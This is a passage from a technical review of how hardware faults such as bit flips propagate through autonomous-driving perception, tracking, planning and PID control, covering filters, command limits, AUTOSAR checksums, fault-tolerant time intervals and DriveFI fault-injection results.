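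Without a second sensor, perception errors can reach the wheels. The lane-keeping function that Hegde and colleagues tested relied on one camera network, and some flipped weights made the car leave its lane. Yuan and Kurdahi tested a modular stack in which a network builds a bird's-eye view from several cameras, a second trained network plans the path, and a PID controller steers. They injected one, three or five bit flips into each module. Flips in perception made the car fail its task more often, flips in planning had a larger effect, and flips in control had the largest. The planner in this stack is a small neural network, so it may have no branches like those in velocity_set that skip a corrupted input.

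The driver-assistance system openpilot has even less processing between perception and control. Its network directly outputs quantities such as the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* notes that the last layers are linear, so they cannot mask an error that reaches them. Flipping two weight bits chosen to do harm made the car leave its lane in up to 76% of simulations. Flipping the sign bits of two random weights left the rate at 1%, the same as without faults. Most errors in this network are therefore harmless for reasons other than masking in the last layers, such as the small influence of a single weight.

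In drone tests by Wan and colleagues, errors in perception caused fewer failed missions than errors in planning and control, but the failure rate still reached 3.6% for the node that checks for collisions. Across these studies, perception masked more errors than the later stages did, though a failure rate of exactly zero appeared only in particular stacks and scenarios.

### Phantoms in newer versions of Autoware

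In current versions of Autoware, *costmap_generator* still combines predicted objects with non-ground lidar points, which cover obstacles that the software cannot detect as objects. Version 1.8.0 also sends the planner the object list, the obstacle points and a map of occupied space as separate outputs. A planner that uses all three may notice an obstacle that is missing from the list.

Newer versions of Autoware also check for phantom objects. The *obstacle pointcloud based validator* deletes a detected object if too few lidar points lie on it, and the default minimum is 10. If a bit flip creates a phantom on an empty stretch of road, this check would normally delete it, even if it came from the lidar detector. The older fusion rule would have kept a phantom from that detector.

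The check can also delete real objects. A user reported to Autoware that the check removed traffic cones the detector had found correctly, because small objects reflect few points. Raising the minimum number of points would remove more phantom objects but also more real cones. The check also assumes that the lidar points are correct.

Some of these protections are optional. Autoware 2.0.0 includes a filter that can use the map of occupied space to remove stray lidar points, but the standard launch files do not start it. Engineers therefore have to check a car's configuration as well as its source code to know whether it masks an error. None of these documents includes propagation rates, so the 2022 and 2024 measurements remain the best available for Autoware.

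### How a tracker bridges or stores an error

When a detector misses an object, a tracker can predict the object's position from earlier frames. In DriveFI's GPU tests, some misclassifications lasted up to eight frames, but the stack eventually masked them. At 7.5 frames a second, eight frames last just over a second, during which a car moving at 33.5 metres a second travels about 36 metres.

A tracker cannot fill a gap in detections of an object it has not yet tracked. In Apollo, deleting or misclassifying a pedestrian who was just entering the world model could therefore make the car unsafe, and Jha and colleagues found that moment to be among the most dangerous.

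The same memory can preserve a wrong value. If a fault corrupts the state that a Kalman filter has stored for an object, the filter's next forecast will also be wrong. For example, if the fault adds 10 metres a second to a vehicle's stored speed, the forecast position will be 5 metres off after half a second, and the tracker may no longer match the correct detection to that vehicle. The driverless-car company Motional reports tracker failures after detection errors and identifies the Kalman filter's dependence on the previous state alone as a weakness.

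A tracker's settings determine which errors it masks and which it retains. The lidar maker Blickfeld offers two such settings, sensitivity and survival probability. Sensitivity controls how readily the tracker starts to follow a new object. At a low value, an object has to appear clearly in several consecutive frames, so a phantom that lasts one frame never becomes a track, but the car also reacts later to a real pedestrian. Survival probability controls how long a track lasts without new detections. If the tracker multiplies an object's probability of existence by this value in each missed frame, a setting of 0.8 leaves about a third of the original probability after five missed frames, and a setting of 0.5 leaves 3%. A high value keeps a hidden cyclist in the world model, but also keeps a phantom that has already become a track.

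Some stacks also feed stored tracking data back into detection. When the detector cannot identify a cluster of lidar points, Autoware's *detection_by_tracker* package fits the cluster to the size of a tracked object so that detection continues. If a fault has corrupted the stored size, this step could fit correct new points to the wrong size.

Lucchetti and colleagues propose using memory to cover a much longer gap in Apollo. Apollo's perception module takes up to 4 seconds to restart after a crash, but its prediction module forecasts each object's movement 8 seconds ahead. The stack could save the latest forecasts and plan with them until perception returns. This would work only if the saved forecasts were correct, and they could not include a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the module crashed.

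How much missing data a car can tolerate also depends on what it is doing. When Yuan and Kurdahi's camera-based stack randomly lost 10% of its camera frames, it completed 94% of vehicle-following runs and 89% of sharp turns, but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. With 1% missing, it completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres.

Late or slowly drifting perception is harder to compensate for than a lost frame, because each new frame seems to confirm the error. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 18,350 simulations with corrupted perception outputs, in which cars crossed a street without traffic lights. Delays and drift significantly increased the risk of a collision. The tests covered only this type of crossing and did not measure how often hardware faults would cause such errors. However, a wrong value stored in a tracker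 or position estimate could produce a similar drift.

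## How errors in planning and control change steering, throttle and brake commands

An error that gets past sensor fusion and the planner's branches corrupts a value the control module uses. This value may be a point on the planned trajectory, the car's measured speed or position, or one of the controller's internal variables. The controller computes a command from it in one short calculation, and few later steps can mask the error.

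### The PID formula

A PID controller calculates its command u from e, the gap between a target and a measurement:

u(t) = Kp e(t) + Ki ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd de(t)/dt

From left to right, these are the proportional, integral and derivative terms, and the gains Kp, Ki and Kd set their strength. Software runs in steps of length Δt, so it replaces the integral with a sum and the rate of change with a difference:

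uₖ = Kp eₖ + Ki Δt Σ eⱼ + Kd (eₖ − eₖ₋₁) / Δt

The same formula can control speed or steering, as *PID Controller* describes.

### One misread speed

Scenic, a language for writing driving scenarios, includes a speed controller adapted from CARLA. Its default gains are Kp = 0.5, Ki = 0.2 and Kd = 0.1, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The integral term sums only the last ten differences between target and actual speed, and the controller clips its output to between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle).

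Suppose the car is driving at its target speed of 20 m/s, and a fault makes the controller read 10 m/s for one cycle. In the table, we assume the true speed stays at 20 m/s and the car needs no throttle to hold it.

| Cycle | Gap (m/s) | Proportional | Derivative | Integral | Sum | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 1 |
| Next cycle | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0.2 | −9.8 | −1 |
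| Following eight cycles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After that | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proportional term raises the throttle command because the car seems too slow. The derivative term raises it further because the gap between target and measured speed has suddenly grown, then changes sign when the correct reading returns. The integral term retains a small effect from the wrong gap until that gap drops out of the list of ten.

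In a real car the speed would change too. If full throttle gives 3 m/s² and full braking 8 m/s², the car gains 0.3 m/s in one 0.1 s cycle and loses 0.8 m/s in the next. It ends up 0.5 m/s slower than before, although the wrong reading had made it seem too slow.

How long the remainder lasts depends on the controller's code. CARLA's *PIDController.h* (2020) adds only the present and previous gaps, so a wrong reading drops out of the total after one more cycle. A controller that adds all past gaps keeps the error until opposite gaps cancel it. In the example, the wrong reading adds 10 m/s × 0.1 s, or 1 metre, to the total, so the car would have to travel 1 metre further than planned to cancel it.

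### Wrong trajectory points and stored variables

A wrong target speed has the same effect on Scenic's controller as a wrong measurement. If the trajectory specifies 30 m/s instead of 20, the gap is again 10 m/s and the controller issues the commands in the table. In the test vehicle described in NEWSLab NTU's *control details*, however, the derivative term uses only the measured speed, so it jumps after a wrong measurement but not after a wrong target.

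Scenic's steering controller uses the sideways distance from the trajectory, with Kp = 0.3, Kd = 0.2 and Ki = 0. If a trajectory point shifts sideways by 1 metre for one cycle, the proportional and derivative terms add up to 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3. The controller clips this to 1, which is full steering to one side. In the next cycle the derivative term is −2, and the controller commands full steering to the other side.

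Trajectory errors can last longer than errors inside the controller because planners usually run less often than controllers. A stack that plans 10 times a second and sends 100 commands a second uses each trajectory for ten commands, so one wrong trajectory can corrupt all ten. Holding old outputs is risky even when they are correct. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a driving network's score fell sharply when the car held each command for a fifth of a second, but hardly changed when a fast controller kept updating the commands between camera results.

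A wrong value in a stored variable can last for the rest of the drive. Suppose a flipped sign bit changes Kp from 0.5 to −0.5. If the car then goes 1 m/s too fast, the proportional term adds throttle instead of braking, and the car speeds up further. The integral term still pushes the command toward braking, but at these gains it is too weak to stop the acceleration.

Scenic's steering controller keeps a running total of past gaps and multiplies it by Ki, which is zero, so an ordinary wrong number in the total has no effect. But zero times NaN is NaN, so if a single NaN enters the total, every later steering command is also NaN. Neither the limit on the total nor the final clipping removes it. The speed controller recovers from a NaN after ten cycles, when the value drops out of its list.

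Even a modest steering offset can be dangerous if it persists. *Beyond Planning* describes a test with a constant offset of 0.10, in which a version of the system with a PID controller crashed while turning left at a junction at night. The offset simulated a badly adjusted vehicle, but a corrupted stored value could have the same effect.

### What a low-pass filter does to an error

Many stacks smooth the controller's output with a low-pass filter. A simple one mixes each new value x with its own previous output:

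yₖ = 0.2 xₖ + 0.8 yₖ₋₁

If the filter's input x is wrong by E for one cycle, the output is wrong by 0.2E in that cycle, then by 0.16E, 0.128E, 0.1024E and so on. The largest error is a fifth of E, but the errors add up to 0.2E / (1 − 0.8) = E. The filter spreads the error over later cycles without reducing its total, unless clipping or feedback removes some of it.

The total matters because the effects of successive commands on the car's motion add up. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles is driving at 20 m/s, and its steering angle is wrong by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) for 0.03 seconds. In a simple model without tyre slip, the car's heading changes by about 1.2 degrees, with or without the filter. If nothing corrects the heading, the car drifts about 40 centimetres sideways in the next second, but the controller normally starts to correct it well before then.

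The steering mechanism also acts as a low-pass filter. In the standard settings of Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd*, the assumed steering delay is 0.24 seconds and the assumed time constant is 0.27 seconds. The controller sends a command every 0.03 seconds. A command that is wrong for one cycle therefore moves the wheels by only about a tenth of the error, and the controller sends eight more commands before the wheels start to move.

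Clipping can remove part of the total, but the result depends on whether clipping comes before or after the filter. The table shows the results of both orders for the misread speed from the earlier example.

| Cycle | Clipping only | Clipping, then filter | Filter, then clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| One cycle later | −1 | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Two cycles later | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
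| Three cycles later | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

If the software clips first, the filter never receives the value 15.2, and the throttle stays at or below 0.2. If it filters first, the car gets full throttle, followed by unwanted throttle that fades slowly. The NEWSLab vehicle filters first, with a weight of 0.25, and then clips.

When clipping holds a command at its limit, the integral term can keep accumulating the gap even though the command can't go any further. Many controllers therefore include a correction called anti-windup. The NEWSLab controller can stop adding to the total while its output is at a limit. In the example, the wrong reading would then add nothing to the total.

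ROS offers a method called back-calculation, which adjusts the integral term in proportion to the amount that clipping removed. With a time constant of 1 second, this safeguard for normal driving would reverse the direction of the error in the example. It would leave a remainder of about −0.2 instead of +0.2, so the car would brake slightly instead of accelerating.

### Limits on range and rate

A range limit replaces any excessive value with the largest one allowed, so an impossibly high throttle value becomes full throttle, which is still wrong. Lower limits contain errors better but also restrict correct commands. For example, freneticlib contains a copy of CARLA's controller that caps throttle at 0.75 and braking at 0.3 by default. The braking cap keeps false braking fairly gentle, but it also prevents this controller from braking hard in a real emergency.

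A rate limit restricts how much a command can change in one cycle, so it protects well against brief errors but poorly against lasting ones. The same controller lets steering change by at most 0.1 per cycle. Given the steering demands from the shifted trajectory point, full steering to one side and then to the other, it would output 0.1 in the first cycle and return to 0 in the second. If the wrong point stayed for three cycles or more, the steering would reach the proportional term's full output of 0.3.

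Rate limits also depend on a stored value, the previous command, which a fault can corrupt. If a fault changes the stored steering value from 0 to 0.8 and the limit is 0.1 per cycle, the controller outputs 0.7 in the next cycle and takes eight cycles to return to zero, even though the steering demand is correct throughout.

Autoware applies its limits in a final module that selects a command source, such as the autonomous driving software or the emergency handler, and passes its commands to the vehicle. According to Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, this module limits speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), steering angle and steering rate. It also limits the difference between the commanded and measured steering angles, which helps if the stored previous command is wrong. The module reports when a limit is active, which other software can treat as a warning.

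Most of these limits depend on the car's speed, so a wrong speed can loosen them. Suppose a limit allows 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At 20 m/s, the example car may steer by up to 0.035 radians, so the limit would cut an error of 0.1 radians to about a third. If the software misreads the speed as 10 m/s, it allows up to 0.14 radians and does not reduce the error at all.

According to Autoware's *PID (Trajectory Follower)*, the speed controller also caps the proportional, integral and derivative terms separately, so that a sudden jump in the derivative term doesn't overwhelm the other two.

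Plausible wrong values pass all these limits, and errors that arise after the last limit escape it altogether.

### What checksums can catch

The command still has to travel over the vehicle's network. The *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) from AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises car software, defines protections for such messages, including a counter, an identifier for the type of data, the message length, a timeout and a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender calculates the CRC, a checksum, from the message, and the receiver calculates it again. If the results differ, the message has changed on the way.

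AUTOSAR's *SWS E2ELibrary* lists repeated, lost, inserted, reordered, corrupted and delayed messages as faults. These are all faults in message delivery, and the list does not include the sender calculating the wrong command.

| What goes wrong | Does the protection catch it? |
|---|---|
| A bit flips on the network | Yes, through the checksum |
| A bit flips in memory after the software has calculated the checksum | Yes, through the checksum |
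| The command is wrong before the software calculates the checksum | No |
| A message is lost or repeated | Yes, through the counter |
| The controller stops sending | Yes, through the timeout |
| The computer keeps sending an old command in new messages | No |

The second row covers a command that waits in unprotected memory until the network hardware sends it. The hardware calculates the CAN bus checksum only when it sends the message, so the checksum would match a command that was already corrupted. A checksum that the driving software calculates earlier can detect this corruption. Any CRC detects a single flipped bit, but an 8-bit CRC misses about 1 in 256 completely random corruptions.

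The third row matters most for processor faults. If an error in planning or control changes the commanded steering angle, the software calculates a valid checksum for the wrong angle, and the steering turns to that angle.

Whether a timeout detects a slowed controller depends on its threshold. Autoware normally sends about 33 commands a second, and its monitor gives a warning below 5 a second and reports an error below 1, so a fault that slowed the controller to 6 commands a second would trigger neither. The vehicle's own interface is supposed to make an emergency stop if commands arrive too rarely for the current speed.

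### Bit flips on embedded hardware

In *ADDT*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of perception, planning and control. They ran a modular stack on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, in the hardware-in-the-loop set-up that FaultGene later used. The FastBEV network built a bird's-eye view from the cameras, a lattice planner chose a path from a set of candidates, and a PID controller followed it.

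Yu and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle, taking sharp turns and overtaking. In each situation, they injected one, three or five bit flips into perception, planning or control. They counted a run as a failure if the car left its lane or hit another vehicle.

Control faults did the most harm. In sharp turns, the car succeeded in 90.67% of runs with one control fault and 66.90% with five. Perception faults did the least harm, probably because later stages had more chances to mask them.

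How much harm a fault caused also depended on the driving situation. Control faults were especially harmful in sharp turns, which leave little room for steering errors. Planning faults were more harmful during overtaking than in the other situations, because the car has to decide quickly when to change lanes.

Five faults reduced the chance of success about as much as they would if each acted independently. If each fault left a 90.67% chance of success, five would leave 61%, slightly less than the measured 66.90%. Five transient faults in one short manoeuvre are extremely unlikely in normal use, so the result for one fault is more relevant to real cars.

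Even so, a failure rate of about 9% for a single bit flip is surprisingly high. The stack sends 100 commands a second, so an ordinary calculation error would corrupt the command for only a hundredth of a second, and the steering would hardly have time to respond. Many of the failures may have come from flips that corrupted a stored variable or crashed a process. The success rates combine all these cases, so they do not measure how dangerous one silently corrupted command is.

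Perception faults could also cause a crash. In one overtaking run, bit flips kept the perception module from detecting the vehicle ahead for three frames. The planner treated the space as free, and the car crashed in the next frame.

Perception errors can also delay commands. In fault-free tests, when a scene contained more than 40 objects, the time from sensor input to command exceeded the 100-millisecond limit that Yu and colleagues set. A bit flip that adds many phantom objects to a scene could therefore make the planner respond late, even if the planner eventually ignores them all.

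Test scenarios that Yuan and Kurdahi generated with FaultGene in 2026 gave the same ranking. Their stack had a neural planner instead of a lattice planner, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on one planning method. But the tests do not confirm the ranking independently, because they used the ADDT platform, and Yuan and Kurdahi trained FaultGene's language model on scenarios they had adjusted to match earlier ADDT runs. The adjustment could make a fault more severe if the fault had no visible effect, so the results are better evidence for the ranking than for how often a random fault causes a failure.

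Yuan and Kurdahi also tested PilotNet, an end-to-end steering network, but only with lost camera frames. The comparison of bit flips covers only the modular stack.

Xie and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a Minecraft agent, whose planner was sensitive to errors and whose plans stayed in use for many steps. The effect of an error therefore depends on the algorithm and how long its output is used, as well as on how close the stage is to the actuators.

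### Harm per fault and harm per hour

The ADDT ranking is based on equal numbers of faults in each stage. The order could be different per hour of operation, because faults have more time to occur during a longer calculation, as with Autoware's individual nodes.

Wan and colleagues measured how long each stage of Autoware takes in one pass from sensor to command:

| Stage | Time (milliseconds) | Share of total |
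|---|---|---|
| Perception | 58 | 35% |
| Localization | 69 | 42% |
| Planning | 35 | 21% |
| Control | 2 | 1% |

If faults occur in proportion to these times, perception receives 29 times as many as control. In ADDT's sharp turns, 9.33% of control faults caused a failure. At that rate, perception would cause more failures per hour than control if more than about 0.32% of its faults led to one. This estimate is rough because it combines measurements from two different stacks.

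It also assumes that both stages run equally often, but the ADDT stack sends ten commands for every image. If control takes 2 milliseconds each time, perception receives only 2.9 times as many faults as control, and the threshold rises to about 3.2%.

*Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) measured a planner and a controller on a Jetson TX2 computer steering a car-like robot. One plan took 59.8 milliseconds on average, and one control calculation took about 0.4 milliseconds. The controller process still used more of a processor core than the planner process, about 6% compared with about 4%, because the controller ran 20 times a second and its process also had other work to do. A random fault in that core would therefore have been more likely to hit the controller process.

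Running time also doesn't account for how much hardware each part uses. Perception networks occupy many parallel circuits on a GPU, while a PID controller needs only part of one CPU core. Perception also stores far more values. YoloP has nearly eight million weights, while a speed controller like Scenic's keeps 13 numbers (three gains and ten past gaps). Without ECC, bit flips in memory are therefore far more likely to hit the network.

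In the modular driving stacks tested so far, a single fault is therefore more dangerous in control than in perception. Perception may well cause more failures per hour of operation, however, because it has many more places where faults can occur. To find out, researchers would need to measure the failure rate per fault and the number of faults per hour for each stage of the same stack.

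## When a wrong command makes the vehicle unsafe

Whether a wrong command is dangerous depends on how much room the car has left. In their 2019 DriveFI paper, Jha and colleagues express this margin as the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to come to a halt. The car is safe while δ is positive both lengthwise and sideways. Lane boundaries count as obstacles, so a car that leaves its lane is unsafe even if the next lane is empty.

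### The equations of motion

The paper describes the car by its position (x, y), speed v, heading θ and steering angle φ:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = v tan φ / L

Here L is the distance between the axles. The first two equations describe the car moving in the direction it points. The third gives the rate at which its heading changes, which increases with speed and steering angle.

To find d_stop, Jha and colleagues assume an emergency stop in which the car brakes at a constant rate b and holds its steering angle. On a straight road this gives

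d_stop = v² / 2b

At 33.5 m/s, roughly the US motorway limit, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 93.5 metres.

The model leaves out skidding, slopes and the weather. Jha and colleagues define the braking rate as the maximum comfortable deceleration, so a car with a slightly negative δ may still avoid a collision by braking harder. At 8 m/s², the same car would stop in 70 metres.

### One frame or one second of unwanted throttle

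Suppose the car should hold 33.5 m/s, but a fault makes it accelerate at 2 m/s². The extra speed lengthens its stopping distance, and the car travels slightly further than planned while the error lasts.

| Duration of the error | Speed gained | Added stopping distance | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame at 30 Hz | 0.07 m/s | 0.4 m | 1 mm |
| One frame at 7.5 Hz | 0.27 m/s | 1.5 m | 2 cm |
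| One second | 2 m/s | 11.5 m | 1 m |

For an unwanted acceleration a that lasts for a time t, the total loss of safety potential is

v a t / b + ½ a t² (1 + a/b)

The loop rate matters because a wrong value often lasts until the stack computes the next one. That takes four times as long at 7.5 Hz as at 30 Hz, so the car loses four times as much room.

The first term is by far the larger at motorway speed, but it matters only if the car has to stop. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the car only has to slow back down to that speed, and the gap shrinks by the second term alone. After a one-second error, the gap shrinks by 1.3 metres instead of 12.5. Many wrong throttle commands probably go unnoticed for this reason.

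The outcome also depends on how much room the car had when the error began. In an example from the DriveFI paper, a human driver cuts in front of a car travelling at 33.5 m/s, which reduces the car's safety potential from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes.

The paper assumes a 30 Hz loop for this example, but at that rate a single wrong frame is unlikely to cause the crash. With braking at 6 m/s², one frame at 30 Hz would use up 2 metres only if the unwanted acceleration were about 10.7 m/s², more than an ordinary car can produce. At 7.5 Hz, about 2.6 m/s² would be enough. The crash is plausible if the loop is slow, if the error lasts several frames, or if the other vehicle is still closing the gap.

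### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 expresses the limit as a time. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, and safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within it. If the hazardous event is the moment δ reaches zero, the throttle example gives these intervals:

| Safety potential at the start | Time until it is gone | Complete frames at 30 Hz | Complete frames at 7.5 Hz |
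|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.18 s | 5 | 1 |
| 10 m | 0.82 s | 24 | 6 |
| 20 m | 1.52 s | 45 | 11 |

A detector that waits for three suspicious frames before reacting would take 0.1 seconds at 30 Hz, which is just fast enough for the 2-metre case. At 7.5 Hz it would take 0.4 seconds, which is too late.

Choosing δ = 0 as the hazardous event is a convention. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The hazard begins when the score passes a threshold. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but it then applies to every test.

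An error can also be intermittent. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) calculates what happens when a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s repeatedly stops braking. The planned braking is gentle, at 1 m/s², and would stop the car 5 metres short of the vehicle. After each interruption, the car brakes harder to make up for the lost braking, up to a limit of 8 m/s².

Interruptions totaling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision in this scenario, however they are distributed. Those totaling more than 3.57 seconds can cause one in the highest of the four severity classes. Timing also matters. Two interruptions totaling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s in one example, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result.

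With these numbers, the shortest interruption that leads to contact starts when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8 metres from the other vehicle. The car had more than 100 metres to spare at the start of the manoeuvre, but gentle braking had used up nearly all of it. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) can therefore be short even at low speed.

A car can also leave extra distance to the vehicle ahead in case its own acceleration is wrong for a time. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, requires a gap large enough for the worst case. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), in the worst case the car accelerates at its maximum rate for its whole response time while the vehicle ahead is already braking.

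With a response time of one second, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s² for both vehicles, the required gap at 33.5 m/s is 46 metres. The acceleration accounts for 12.5 metres of this, the same distance lost in the one-second throttle error. A car that keeps this gap can therefore avoid a collision despite such an error, even if the vehicle ahead starts an emergency stop at the same moment, as long as the car brakes as soon as the second is over.

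### The same estimate for steering

When a car should be driving straight, a small steering error ε at the road wheels makes it accelerate sideways at about v²ε/L, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. At 33.5 m/s, with 2.8 metres between the axles, an error of 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) produces a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s².

The car has no sideways speed at the start, so the first term of the loss formula is zero. If the controller then steers back equally hard, an error of t seconds shifts the car sideways by a total of 2t² metres. An error lasting one frame shifts it by 2 millimetres at 30 Hz and by under 4 centimetres at 7.5 Hz. An error lasting one second shifts it by 2 metres.

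An error lasting 0.65 seconds would move a typical car 0.85 metres sideways, which is the distance to its lane boundary. This sideways movement grows with the square of the error's duration, so brief errors move the car very little.

The simple equations soon stop holding as the steering error grows. At this speed, an error of 0.1 radians would require a sideways acceleration of 40 m/s², four times gravity, and the tyres would slide long before that. If the tyres could provide 8 m/s² in either direction, an error lasting 0.33 seconds would take the car to the lane boundary.

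These figures assume that the correction starts immediately. After a one-frame error at 7.5 Hz and 2 m/s², every half second of delay adds 13 centimetres.

DriveFI's stopping-distance test is much stricter sideways than lengthwise, because it assumes the car holds its steering angle throughout the emergency stop. A steering error of 0.005 radians, held for 93.5 metres, carries the car 7.8 metres sideways. The safety potential would be negative as soon as the error appeared, even though a car that steered back would stay in its lane. A negative sideways value is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a negative lengthwise one.

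Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues at the steering maker JTEKT and the Japan Automobile Research Institute calculated the FTTI for a complete loss of steering in a bend (*Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, 2020). They assumed that the wheels return to straight ahead, so the car runs wide. At 100 km/h in a bend with a radius of 380 metres, the sideways acceleration is about 2 m/s², the same as in the estimate above. The car leaves its lane after 0.99 seconds by calculation and 1.08 seconds in a simulator.

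A backup has much less time than that to take over, because the car needs about half a second to settle after the steering returns. That leaves 0.49 seconds. In a tighter bend, with a radius of 88 metres at 50 km/h, the calculated FTTI is 0.74 seconds and only 0.24 seconds remain. The prototype met this limit easily because its second control unit ran in step with the first and took over within 10 milliseconds.

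The simple calculation was too pessimistic in tight bends because it assumes that the wheels straighten instantly. In a 15-metre bend at 20 km/h, it gave 0.59 seconds, compared with 1.23 seconds in the simulator.

Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, measured the interval by injecting faults into a simulated city car at up to 45 km/h. The car was allowed to stray 0.655 metres. The shortest intervals were 645 milliseconds for steering faults and 625 milliseconds for faults in the satellite positioning signal, yet they also conclude that the car tolerates a permanent positioning failure for only 177 milliseconds. They do not explain the difference. Perhaps the car can recover from an outage of at most 177 milliseconds but takes 625 milliseconds to drift out of bounds.

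Lasting faults in a neural network show a similar contrast between steering and speed. In the openpilot tests in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)*, bit flips in the network's weights led to a hazard in 1.3 to 2.2 seconds when chosen to disturb the steering, and in 4.7 seconds when chosen to cause acceleration. Injecting the flips at a risky moment instead of a random one raised the share of runs with an unsafe following distance from 31% to 42%.

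### DriveFI's tests of wrong module outputs

DriveFI tested how such errors affect whole driving stacks. NVIDIA's DriveAV drove three motorway scenarios in the DriveSim simulator, and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 drove three urban ones in CARLA. The cars used two cameras and a lidar, and new sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second. A situation counted as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of the closest obstacle ahead or strayed more than 0.80 metres from the lane centre.

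The cars normally stayed far from both limits. In fault-free runs of the two scenarios that the paper reports in detail, the median closest distance was 16 metres for DriveAV and 11.19 metres for Apollo. The median largest deviation from the lane centre was 2 centimetres for DriveAV and 31 centimetres for Apollo.

None of the scenarios had a vehicle behind the car that could rear-end it, so unwanted braking looks safer in these tests than it would be in traffic.

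Besides injecting faults into the GPU, DriveFI overwrote the outputs of software modules. Its random campaigns chose both the output and the wrong value at random. Its fixed campaigns used 41 corruptions, each of which forced a particular output to a particular value, such as full throttle or a missing obstacle. Each kind of campaign had two versions, one that corrupted a single frame and one that corrupted 10 to 100 consecutive frames, or 1.3 to 13 seconds at 7.5 Hz.

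No single-frame corruption at a random time caused a hazard, not even full throttle or full steering. This fits the estimates above. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for one frame at 7.5 Hz would bring a car only about 2 centimetres closer to a vehicle that keeps its speed. DriveFI's targeted search found dangerous single-frame faults, but it had to select when to inject them.

Random corruption over many frames had visible effects without causing a hazard:

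| Most extreme value in any run | Fault-free | 10 to 100 random wrong frames |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, closest distance | 8.7 m | 8.0 m |
| Apollo, distance from lane centre | 0.34 m | 0.70 m |
| DriveAV, closest distance | 15.2 m | 12.6 m |
| DriveAV, distance from lane centre | 0.024 m | 0.43 m |

Apollo came within 10 centimetres of the sideways limit. Random values probably do less harm than fixed ones because successive errors can partly cancel, whereas a fixed value such as full throttle pushes the car the same way in every frame.

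A few runs with 10 to 100 corrupted frames ended in a hazard. One sentence in the paper attributes these runs to the random campaign, but the paper also reports that that campaign caused no hazards, and the hazardous run it describes had the throttle fixed at its maximum.

### Braking in time and braking too late

In one DriveAV run, the throttle was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, or about 4 seconds. The car sped up, and the stack responded by braking. To measure the extra braking, Jha and colleagues added up the brake commands since the start of the run and subtracted the corresponding total for the fault-free runs. The difference grew until step 232 and then stayed constant, which means the stack had finished correcting the error and was braking normally again.

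In another run, 30 frames of maximum throttle began at step 400, and the car did not have enough time to stop. Jha and colleagues conclude that the stack's ability to compensate depends on when the faults occur and how many there are. However, the two runs are not directly comparable because the second appears to come from Apollo in town traffic.

If a wrong command accelerates a car at 2 m/s² for four seconds, the car gains 8 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² then removes the extra speed in 1.3 seconds, but by that time the car is 21 metres closer to a vehicle ahead that has held the car's original speed. The car would hit that vehicle if the gap had been 15 metres, whereas with a gap of 30 metres the driver would notice only an unpleasant surge.

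### Which outputs disturbed the car most

Jha and colleagues ranked the module outputs by a module vulnerability factor. This is the percentage of simulations in which the car came closer to an obstacle than in any fault-free run, or strayed further from the lane centre. For Apollo the results were:

- Steering angle: 46%
- Lane classification: 43%
- Obstacle classification: 10%
- Throttle: 7%

The factor measures disturbance, and most of the runs it counts were not hazardous. Without faults, Apollo never strayed more than 0.34 metres from the lane centre, so a deviation of 0.35 metres counts even though the hazard limit is 0.80 metres. This is partly why steering and lane errors rank highest. Throttle errors rank last, not far above the roughly 4% that chance alone could produce, yet one caused the only hazardous run the paper describes.

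Steering and throttle were also vulnerable in DriveAV. Its free-space detection, a separate network that identifies drivable road, helped protect it when faults made it lose lanes or obstacles. The network also helps when a fault corrupts an obstacle's distance, because it still marks the road under the obstacle as occupied. Tracking from earlier frames may also have helped protect DriveAV. Free-space detection cannot correct a wrong steering angle or throttle value, because these errors arise after the planner has used the network's output.

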